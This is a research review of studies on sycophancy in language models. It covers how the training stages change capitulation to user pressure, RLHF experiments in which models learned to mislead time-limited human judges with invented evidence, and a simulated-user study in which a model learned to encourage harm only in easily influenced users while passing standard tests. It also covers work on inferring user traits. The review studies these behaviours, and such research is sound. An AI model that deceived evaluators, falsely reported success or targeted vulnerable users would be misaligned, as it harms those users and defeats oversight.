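In the plain-text format, the typical gap between the model's first and second choices was 3.5 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and 5.0 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. A user's plain suggestion pushed the model by about 2 to 4 at both sizes. Suppose both models start with the right answer and a wrong suggestion pushes each by 4. The base model's gap falls to −0.5, so between the two answers it now favours the wrong one by 62% to 38%. The assistant's gap falls to 1.0, so it still favours the right answer by 73% to 27%. A test that counted changed answers would find sycophancy only in the base model, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

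Post-training (everything after the text-prediction stage) made the typical gap two to twenty times as large. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four sets of questions, so the models became much more confident without becoming much more knowledgeable. Because a user's correction has to overcome the gap, this added confidence makes wrong answers harder to change as well as right ones.

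*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 56 models from six families. On questions where both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model initially preferred the truth, pressure flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the tuned models' answers. The tuned models started with a stronger preference for the truth, but they were not detectably less sensitive to pressure relative to how widely each model's confidence varied. So when SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 gave up fewer correct answers on SycEval after preference training, they may have become more confident without becoming less sensitive to the user's view.

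### Professors and unreliable strangers

Yao and colleagues also varied the source of the suggestion, which could be the user, a professor who specialised in the topic, a stranger, or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Every base model gave more weight to the professor than to the unreliable stranger. The researchers picked ten comparisons of this kind, such as insistence against a tentative guess, and tested them on five pairs of base and finished models with four sets of questions. The difference went in the same direction in the base model and its finished version in 196 of 200 cases.

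The base models' judgment of sources was still fairly crude. Writing "One of the listed options is B" made B more likely, although the sentence doesn't endorse it. Across all the checkpoints, this bare mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, the professor had only slightly more influence than a bare mention, and the unreliable stranger had about the same, so these models did not clearly discount a source with a bad record.

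That discount appeared after post-training. In the chat format, Qwen2.5 assistants with 14 to 72 billion parameters gave an unreliable source 3.6 to 4.3 units less weight, on the scale used for the gap, while the 7-billion-parameter assistant gave it only 0.2 units less. Base models of every size showed almost no discount. Several model families also gave professors and users more credit after post-training, but the Llama 3.1 lineage stayed close to its base model.

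This is the closest these experiments come to finding that post-training improves a model's judgment of people. But judging whether a source is worth believing is different from reading an evaluator whose approval the model might seek. The comparison of large Qwen models also doesn't isolate the preference stage, because it includes only base models and finished assistants.

### Giving up an answer in conversation

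Capitulation followed a different pattern. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The objection gave no reason or alternative answer. They grouped the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its original answer.

This test could be run on three base models. They abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in any group, except that Qwen2.5 exceeded 20% in its two least confident groups. After post-training, models typically abandoned more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% in the most confident group. Models already capitulated after SFT. Tülu 3 capitulated most at that stage and less after DPO, whereas Olmo 2 capitulated more after each stage.

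Suggesting an alternative answer in the second turn had an even stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of questions when it was in the original prompt, but on 61% to 100% when the user said it after the model had answered. Olmo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers at every post-training stage, while Qwen2.5's assistant gave up only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

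Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should resist more when it has a stronger reason to trust its answer. The compliance could come from reading the user or from a blanket habit of giving in. This test can't distinguish the two, because every user who objects seems to want the same thing.

### Why the stage studies disagree

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that post-training largely creates the susceptibility to misleading cues. They tested seven kinds of cue, including a suggested answer and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. Four of the five base models flipped their answers no more than 4% as many times as their tuned versions did. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped 11 answers, while the tuned version flipped about 5,950.

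Firmness can't explain this result, because base models are less confident and the same push should make them flip more often. Gupta and colleagues counted flips without dividing by the number of questions on which a flip was possible, so base models that answered fewer questions correctly without the cue would have had fewer chances to flip. The researchers also looked for signs of the cues in the base models' internal activity and found the clearest trace for suggested answers and almost none for other types of cue. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that base models respond to suggestions, but it doesn't explain why the difference in flips is so large.

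Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's sycophancy changed most during preference training (DPO). They chose 1,000 general-knowledge questions that all their models answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways, from asking "Are you sure?" to claiming that an expert disagreed. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 switched slightly less often after DPO than before it.

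The increase in Olmo 3 came mainly from the pairs in which Qwen3 32B's response was preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's. The larger model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%. Swapping the labels so that the smaller model's responses were preferred reduced the rate to 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data with the same two Qwen models, Tülu 3 capitulated more than twice as often as it had after SFT.

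Hardly any of the responses showed the behaviour the model learned. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and 11 included a user correcting a fact. None of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement. A judge model found slightly less agreement with users in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time. The data therefore didn't reward agreement in the way Shapira and colleagues' theory requires.

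Blank and colleagues think the signal is spread thinly across the dataset, because removing 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. A follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), identified such pairs differently, but removing 30,000 of them also reduced sycophancy only slightly. Training needed at least 75,000 of the pairs that contrasted the two Qwen models to produce the full effect. Capitulation here looks like a by-product of learning to resemble one model more than another, much as the tame foxes followed gestures without having been selected for it.

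Yang and colleagues tested the same two Olmo 3 checkpoints but found that DPO increased regressive answers on SycEval only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their rebuttals always named a wrong answer, and many gave reasons for it. The SFT model already yielded to most of these rebuttals, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues' challenges did not name an alternative answer, and the SFT model resisted most of them. The measured effect of preference training on the same model can therefore be large or small depending on how hard the user pushes.

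*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Huang and Cai gave models short moral stories, such as one in which a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and inserted an initial verdict as if the assistant had already answered. The user then gave an opinion, questioned the verdict, or made a neutral remark. The neutral remark is an important control because an early Olmo 3 checkpoint abandoned the inserted verdict 46% of the time even without pressure.

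In most lineages, models already yielded to pressure before post-training. The effect of an opposing opinion typically changed by 11 percentage points between the base and final models, rising in some lineages and falling in others. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models rarely capitulate, but they tested answers the models themselves had given, while this test used verdicts that someone else had inserted. A base model may not continue the conversation as though the assistant firmly believed an inserted answer.

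Post-training had a clearer effect on which stories made a model yield. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the preference-stage checkpoint to predict this pattern removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's answers without pressure. Using a different assistant trained from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with the same base and similar average sycophancy can therefore yield on quite different stories.

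### Approval learned by imitation

Sycophancy that appears after SFT could still come from human approval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other models, which had already had preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data for the model families they studied. For example, the SFT data for Olmo 3's chat version includes GPT responses.

Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can learn to capitulate through imitation alone. They trained Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint further with SFT on only the chosen responses from the preference data, and capitulation rose, though by less than half as much as with DPO. They did not run the same training on responses from a model that rarely capitulates, so the increase could partly come from additional SFT of any kind.

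Assistant-like text can also affect a base model. Huang and Cai found that after Olmo 3's developers added instruction data (examples of how assistants respond) late in the text-prediction stage, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. The model had not yet gone through SFT or preference training. Qwen2.5 may be another case. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data, and it was the only base model in Gupta and colleagues' study that readily followed misleading cues.

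The pattern has exceptions. Apertus had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, yet it yielded little until SFT. K2-Horizon yielded from its first available pretraining checkpoint. Some form of sycophancy may also appear very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted sycophancy directions from early Olmo 3 checkpoints and added them to the finished assistant. The direction extracted after 420 billion tokens raised the assistant's sycophancy score by 8.5 points, and the one extracted after 1.05 trillion tokens raised it by 8.3. The increases from three other checkpoints in this period could be due to chance.

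As a preliminary check for the influence of human preferences, Yang and colleagues scored a separate dataset of those preferences, which activated their sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did. This doesn't rule out imitation, because the older assistants weren't trained on that dataset and the direction is an uncertain measure of sycophancy. A better experiment would use the same prompts to train three copies of one base model, one on answers written by people, one on answers from an assistant before preference training, and one on answers from the same assistant afterwards. If only the last copy became more sycophantic, that would be strong evidence that the influence of human approval had passed to it through imitation.

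### Prompt format and model size

The base models' high scores on SycEval may come partly from the prompt. In the in-conversation version, Yang and colleagues gave the tuned models the rebuttal as an ordinary message, but gave the base models a plain transcript that ended with the label "Revised Answer:". A revised answer usually differs from the original, so the label may make a base model more likely to change its answer. The tuned models had no such label, so the drop from base to SFT on this benchmark is hard to interpret.

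On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' responses were both coherent and relevant, compared with over 90% for most later checkpoints. Yang and colleagues scored the base models only on these usable responses, which may come from an unrepresentative set of prompts. Gácsi and colleagues faced a similar problem when the most unruly wolf cubs did not finish their tests.

Yao and colleagues handled format more carefully by running every model both as plain text and in a chat template. Base and tuned models responded to suggestions in both formats. Format still affected some details. Base Olmo 2 gave more weight to the user than to the professor until the researchers added speaker labels to its prompts, which reversed the order. The base-model capitulation test also leaves out Olmo 2 because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

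Model size also changes the effect of tuning. De Marez and colleagues tested models from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters and compared each model's worst result across different kinds of pressure. The tuned version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Much of the evidence that distinguishes the effects of SFT from those of preference training comes from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to larger ones.

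In the tests by Yao and colleagues, larger models were still influenced by suggestions, but they gave relatively more weight to the professor. In the plain-text format, Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter assistant favoured the user's opinion over the professor's by 0.25 units, while the largest assistant favoured the professor's by 1.8. The base models shifted in the same direction, so larger models seem to learn this partly from text. The developers of the strongest commercial models do not release a checkpoint from every stage of training, so outside researchers cannot repeat these comparisons on them.

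### Whether these tests measure reading

A model can score high on some sycophancy tests without using any information about the user. In one part of ELEPHANT, a model reads two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and counts as sycophantic if it tells both people they are not at fault. Tülu 3's final version did this in 99.7% of pairs. But Olmo 3's base model did so in 98.6%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a preference for one label regardless of the account.

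The sycophancy direction has a similar flaw. When Yang and colleagues strengthened it, models became more likely to choose "Agree" even when the user's position was "Disagree". The direction apparently represents a tendency to say yes as well as to side with the user.

The moral stories are a better test because the user's stated verdict changes while the story stays the same. When Huang and Cai switched that verdict, the probability that Olmo 3's base model would give the matching answer changed by 84 percentage points on average, so the model was clearly using what the user had said. Huang and Cai also worded each opinion both affirmatively and negatively, which makes it less likely that the model was only copying the last verdict it saw. However, the user stated the opinion outright, so the model didn't have to infer it, and the model could follow an opinion without expecting anyone to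 judge its answer.

De Marez and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model pursues what an evaluator rewards. A prompt offering money for a specific wrong answer flipped 33% of answers across all the models, while a reward that didn't favour any answer flipped fewer than 1%. Instruction tuning reduced flips by 9.1 percentage points when the user expressed a false belief, but by only 0.7 points when the user offered a bribe, and that smaller reduction could be due to chance. Both base and tuned models could use an explicit statement of what would earn a reward, and tuning did not make them detectably more likely to follow it.

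## Experiments that train models on people's approval

Researchers who compare checkpoints have to accept whatever feedback the developers used, and for the open models most of it came from other models. Experimenters who choose the feedback themselves can test its effect more directly. Whether the model gets any information about its evaluator is crucial in such an experiment.

### Judges with a time limit

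The model got no such information in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

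Wen and colleagues used proxies for human approval as the reward, rather than having people supply it directly. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because their human judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (r = 0.63).

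The researchers then had people judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
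|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. As a further control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the effect.

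After RLHF, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the tests that judges wrote.

A generally more persuasive style could produce all of these results. The model had no information about the person who would judge its answer, so it could not tailor its answers to individual judges. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, which is consistent with the same style working on most people. The experiment shows that habits learned from an automated stand-in can also work on people, but it doesn't show that the model could tell people apart.

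Haste can't explain the difference by itself, because the judges had the same time limit for both versions. The readers used the full three minutes on each, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, compared with 540). Still, three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a long passage, and judges with an hour might have caught many more of the mistakes.

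### What the model and its reward could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the training code and found that it cut the reading passages to a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage.

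The model could therefore only guess on most questions, and the reward model could not check its guesses, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with Chatbot Arena rewards, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original training. The missing text explains why the model did not become more accurate, but they did not establish which of their other changes stopped the decline.

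Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers called the limited information intentional, because real judges also work without seeing everything. The judges in the earlier work that supplied the ratings had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. They also object that the original paper never mentions these limits. Its appendix does, however, list the reward models' inputs, which do not include a passage.

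This criticism doesn't invalidate the human results, since people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. Its new training also covers only one of the three set-ups and includes no human judges. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues report that rewarding correctness did improve accuracy, so the model could evidently learn something useful from the inputs it had. Their study is good evidence that training can make a model more persuasive when its evaluator can't check the answer, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this.

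### Users who reward different answers

A second experiment from 2024 gave the model information about each evaluator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained assistant, on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with new conversations. Each round of feedback was therefore based on the model's latest behaviour, unlike the fixed pairs in basic DPO.

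At first, every user gave high ratings to some kind of harmful answer. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage self-destructive habits, agree with extreme political views, and claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A model could do all of this by treating every user the same way, because no user wanted anything else.

Williams and colleagues then added a short user profile to each conversation in the emotional-support setting. Some profiles implied that the user was easily influenced and depended on the chatbot, and these simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest implied that the user was independent, and these users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. When the researchers showed the trained model two profiles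 that differed only in the user's character traits, its advice changed with the traits.

The model gave opposite advice to the two groups, which a more persuasive style can't explain. It had learned to tell evaluators apart. By the reasoning in the two-rater example, treating a 2% minority differently is worthwhile only if the cue is right more than 98% of the time. Profiles written to signal the user's type could plausibly be that reliable.

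The assistant might have known from the start that a dependent user would welcome encouragement, in which case training may only have made it more willing to give it. Williams and colleagues also tested other cues, with equal numbers of each type of user. In one test, which helps to address this possibility, the only cue to a user's type was their favourite colour, red for easily influenced users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this cue, and did so faster than with descriptions of the user's character. The researchers suggest that a description of someone as gullible may initially have made the assistant more careful.

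Ordinary text doesn't link liking red to wanting harmful advice, so the model must have learned the connection from feedback. But the colour rule requires no understanding of people. The horse Clever Hans learned in a similar way, finding that a small movement came before a carrot. The colour experiment is strong evidence that approval training can teach a model to tell its evaluators apart, but it provides almost no evidence that the training improves the model's understanding of what they think.

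In another version, both types of user began with identical messages and no distinguishing profile, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of conversations with other users. With equal numbers of each, about four in five of its harmful conversations were with easily influenced users, who would reward the harmful behaviour. If only 2% of users were easily influenced, that share would be about 7% at the same rates. Williams and colleagues expect the model's behaviour to change with the mix, because a wrong guess would lose it reward much more often.

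When the profile was missing and the user's first message gave only faint hints, the model also struggled to tell the types apart using one message, but it managed easily over two turns. So the model could use information that emerged during a conversation, as long as the training conversations had enough turns.

### Simulated users and real feedback

These users were simulated, and in most settings they were copies of the model being trained. Such copies may be easier for the model to predict than people are. Some situations were also artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took harmful risks usually had a good experience afterwards.

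Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what such feedback can produce, not how often it happens. If even a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, a model could learn to single them out. They also point out that repeatedly deploying these models to real people would be expensive and raise ethical problems. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open how reliably a model could recognise the real users who would reward harmful answers. An easily influenced person may give few signs of it, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have more evidence.

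*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test that randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of a chatbot. The researchers had trained two of them partly to earn "Love" reactions, as predicted by a reward model. The moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the baseline, and the more heavily trained version received 28% more. The latter also began to end conversations unnecessarily, a habit it presumably learned because users often reacted warmly to a goodbye. But the researchers found that the training mainly changed the chatbot's personality, which is closer to a general style than to treating particular users differently.

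Paid raters usually reveal less about themselves than users do, though Williams and colleagues note that raters who talk to the model may reveal some information about themselves in their messages.

Real raters also reward agreement less consistently than the simulated users did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human preference data. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

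The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user's claim was true. But when the user was wrong, raters' preferences differed between datasets. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but went against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that annotators' instructions and role matter, as well as who they are. They did not train models on these datasets, so the figures show which preferences a model could learn from each one but not whether it would learn them.

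### Training against model judges

When a model is the judge, an experimenter can change the standard of approval while keeping everything else the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they used one grading rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric.

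The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each model on about 3,300 messages containing claims that might not warrant agreement. Models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge.

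The difference was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values. It also grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. This fits the prediction that more approval training has a larger effect, at least for the disposition to agree. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had looked for values that made a judge favour sycophancy. When they used 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

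The test messages gave no hint of which rubric the judge had used, so each model was applying a habit from training rather than recognising a judge and adjusting to it. Giving a model information about the user can matter more than this kind of training. Placing a matching user profile before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models, with no further training.

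A judge's weaknesses can also shape a model without anyone writing them into a rubric. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models using small judges with 1.7 billion parameters, then had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score the same responses. All the trained models eventually earned very high scores from their own judges. When the small judge graded without reasoning first, the larger judge's scores fell very low. When the small judge did reason first, the larger judge's scores peaked higher but still declined later.

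Training had fitted each model to its own judge, so much of what the models learned did not carry over to a better judge. Each model had only one judge, so training did not reward it for learning to tell judges apart.

Researchers can also ask a model directly what its judge prefers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained a model to write plans that a simulator scored. They collected 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt at the same point in training, with only one plan in each pair having scored points. When shown both plans, the model could not reliably tell which would score higher.

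The researchers take this as evidence that the model's discoveries did not come simply from exploiting the simulator's preferences. The result also suggests that a model can find high-scoring plans without being able to identify which plans its judge will favour. A model may still use knowledge of its judge while writing, even if it can't report that knowledge when asked.

### Democratic and Republican raters

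Most of these experiments gave the model a single standard of approval, but people often disagree about which answer is best. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, built synthetic raters from survey data on Democrats and Republicans in the United States. For each question, a rater preferred the model's answer that had the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. The researchers used DPO to train two copies of each model, one with 90% Democratic raters and the other with 90% Republican raters. They compared the copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differed widely.

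In a separate, exploratory experiment, the researchers trained one copy of each model on equal numbers of Democratic and Republican preferences. Every example stated the user's party. The researchers then checked how often changing the party label changed the model's answer.

| Model | Copies with different raters disagree | Party label changes one model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9% | 3–4% |
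| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 19–24% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6% | Varied with prompt format |

The disagreement between copies may include random differences between training runs, because Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of copies on the same mix of raters. But for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic raters gave answers that were more popular with Democrats in all five runs, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time for any one model. Qwen also kept at least about two-thirds of the partisan difference on subjects it was not trained on, so it had learned more than a list of approved answers.

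These copies didn't need to read their evaluators, because each had shifted as a whole towards its own audience. The experiment with party labels is a better test of whether a model can tell users apart, because a single model had to give different answers to different users.

Mistral did so on about a fifth of the questions. Its answers to Democrats were 5 to 8 points more popular with Democrats, relative to Republicans, than its answers to Republicans were. Some of this may predate the training, since base models in Yang and colleagues' study already tended to side with users who described their background and beliefs. The right baseline for measuring what the feedback added is a copy of the model without the feedback training, given the same labels.

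Qwen barely used the label, although the two groups were the same size and the label identified them perfectly. In theory, these are ideal conditions for learning to treat the groups differently. An incentive to read the evaluator evidently does not guarantee that a model will learn to do so, at least with this amount of training. Williams and colleagues found a much clearer effect with a far smaller minority, but they used a larger model and trained it over many rounds on its own latest responses. Neither study shows which of these differences was responsible. Törnberg and colleagues trained each model only once with party labels, so chance could also explain some of the difference between Qwen and Mistral.

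### Attempts to remove the effect

Mixing feedback from different groups can prevent models from diverging. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on copies of a smaller Qwen model by replacing a growing share of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population. The copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when their feedback was fully separate, 16.9% when half of it was shared, and 3.8% when all of it was shared. The decline was steady, though they ran each condition only once.

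Pooling works here because the prompts don't show which group a preference came from. If the prompt identifies the user, pooled feedback can instead teach one model to satisfy each group separately, as it may have done with Mistral. Pooling could therefore make models more alike while making a single model treat its users more differently.

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback while removing the harmful behaviour. They first added standard safety examples, but even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the emotional-support setting. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming success and began to discourage users from booking at all. The filter effectively became a second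 evaluator, and training favoured responses that passed the filter and pleased the user. The model could have learned these responses without any information about the filter.

Ordinary sycophancy tests also failed to reveal the selective behaviour. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2% were easily influenced scored about the same as the original assistant on these tests and on a toxic language test. Adding safety examples improved the scores of models trained on user feedback, even when their harmful behaviour remained largely intact. The tests did not include the user profiles that triggered the behaviour, so they could not detect misbehaviour limited to the few users a model had learned to recognise.

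## What models infer about the person they are answering

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to identify users who would reward harmful encouragement, but it usually had a short profile of the user. Real users rarely supply one, so a model can adapt to them only by inferring who they are, or what they want, from how they write.

Researchers measure what models infer about users in three ways. They ask a model to guess a writer's traits from a text, or ask it the same questions with different descriptions of the user. They also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the user's traits from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model's answers may not depend on it. If the answers change with the description of the user, the model is using that description, though it may not have drawn an accurate conclusion from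 it.

### Guessing traits from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. It used 520 real Reddit profiles, labelled by hand with eight attributes, according to *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a similar dataset for speech. The models could infer the attributes without having memorised the posts, and alignment training did not prevent this. The researchers kept the profiles private because they are sensitive, so some later studies use invented people.

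*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six leading models on more than 500 synthetic profiles and asked them to infer 12 private attributes of each person. The models were significantly more accurate than human annotators. Synthetic profiles may contain clearer clues than real posts, so the models' advantage may be smaller with real users.

A model can learn to infer a writer's age, job or home town without approval training, because knowing these things helps it predict the writer's next words. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens, inferred personal attributes better than Llama 2 models, trained on 2 trillion. It also found that no single factor it examined, including the amount of text, could explain accuracy. The two families also had different post-training, so the comparison can't show how much approval training contributed.

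### Reading the user from internal activity

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that a chatbot has an internal "user model". They trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their dashboard showed these predictions beside the conversation and let people change them, which changed the chatbot's behaviour.

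The probes were very accurate, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a much simpler method did about as well. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model at all:

| Attribute | Chance | Chen and colleagues' best probes | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% |
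| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% |

Language models playing users with assigned traits had written these conversations, so the wording made the traits obvious. The classifier also relied partly on the style of the model playing the user. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's.

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room it fills:

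(probe score − score from wording alone) / (best possible score − score from wording alone).

For gender, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but the gap between 0.92 and 1 is so small that an error of two points would change the answer completely. Other claims pass the same check. In two tests of whether probes can tell true statements from false ones, wording alone scored about 50%, while the published probes scored 96% to 99%. The result for user traits shows that high accuracy can't establish that Llama 2 has a user model when the words reveal the answer, just as Clever Hans's correct answers could not establish that he did arithmetic. As Garg notes, it doesn't show that Llama 2 lacks a user model.

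Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used real conversations and tested whether the information a model holds about its user affects what it does. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes such as education and intent. They then compressed the model's internal state into a list of 128 numbers and inserted the list into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained only the compression and insertion steps, until the copy's answers about the user were similar to the original model's.

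The researchers then edited the list to see what changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to change one attribute flipped 78% of the model's answers about it, compared with 21% for similar edits to the uncompressed state and 13% for random edits. They also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes, so the edits were far from precise. Changing the user's apparent intent altered whether a model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. This is better evidence for a working user model than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the information influences behaviour.

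Earlier experiments often used explicit cues, such as a sentence stating the user's gender. On Llama 3.1, probes trained on such cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, compared with about 0.70 for probes trained on natural conversations. These scores measure agreement with the model's own inference about the user, which may be wrong. All three models that Holmov and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show when in training the models developed their representations of users.

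Larger commercial models hold similar information. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes training one copy of a Claude model to put internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions mentioned traits of the user, such as gender, although training did not directly reward faithful descriptions.

### What models assume users want

What an evaluator wants matters more for approval than the evaluator's age or gender. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe what a user was probably like and looking for. When users asked for personal advice or described conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers trained probes to detect such assumptions in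 the models' internal activity, then strengthened or weakened that activity. This changed how sycophantic the replies were, mostly in the direction the researchers had predicted.

Human annotators judged the models' assumptions to be only modestly accurate. Annotators saw the descriptions that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, and chose the best. They picked the top-ranked one more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The test was hard because all three descriptions were usually plausible.

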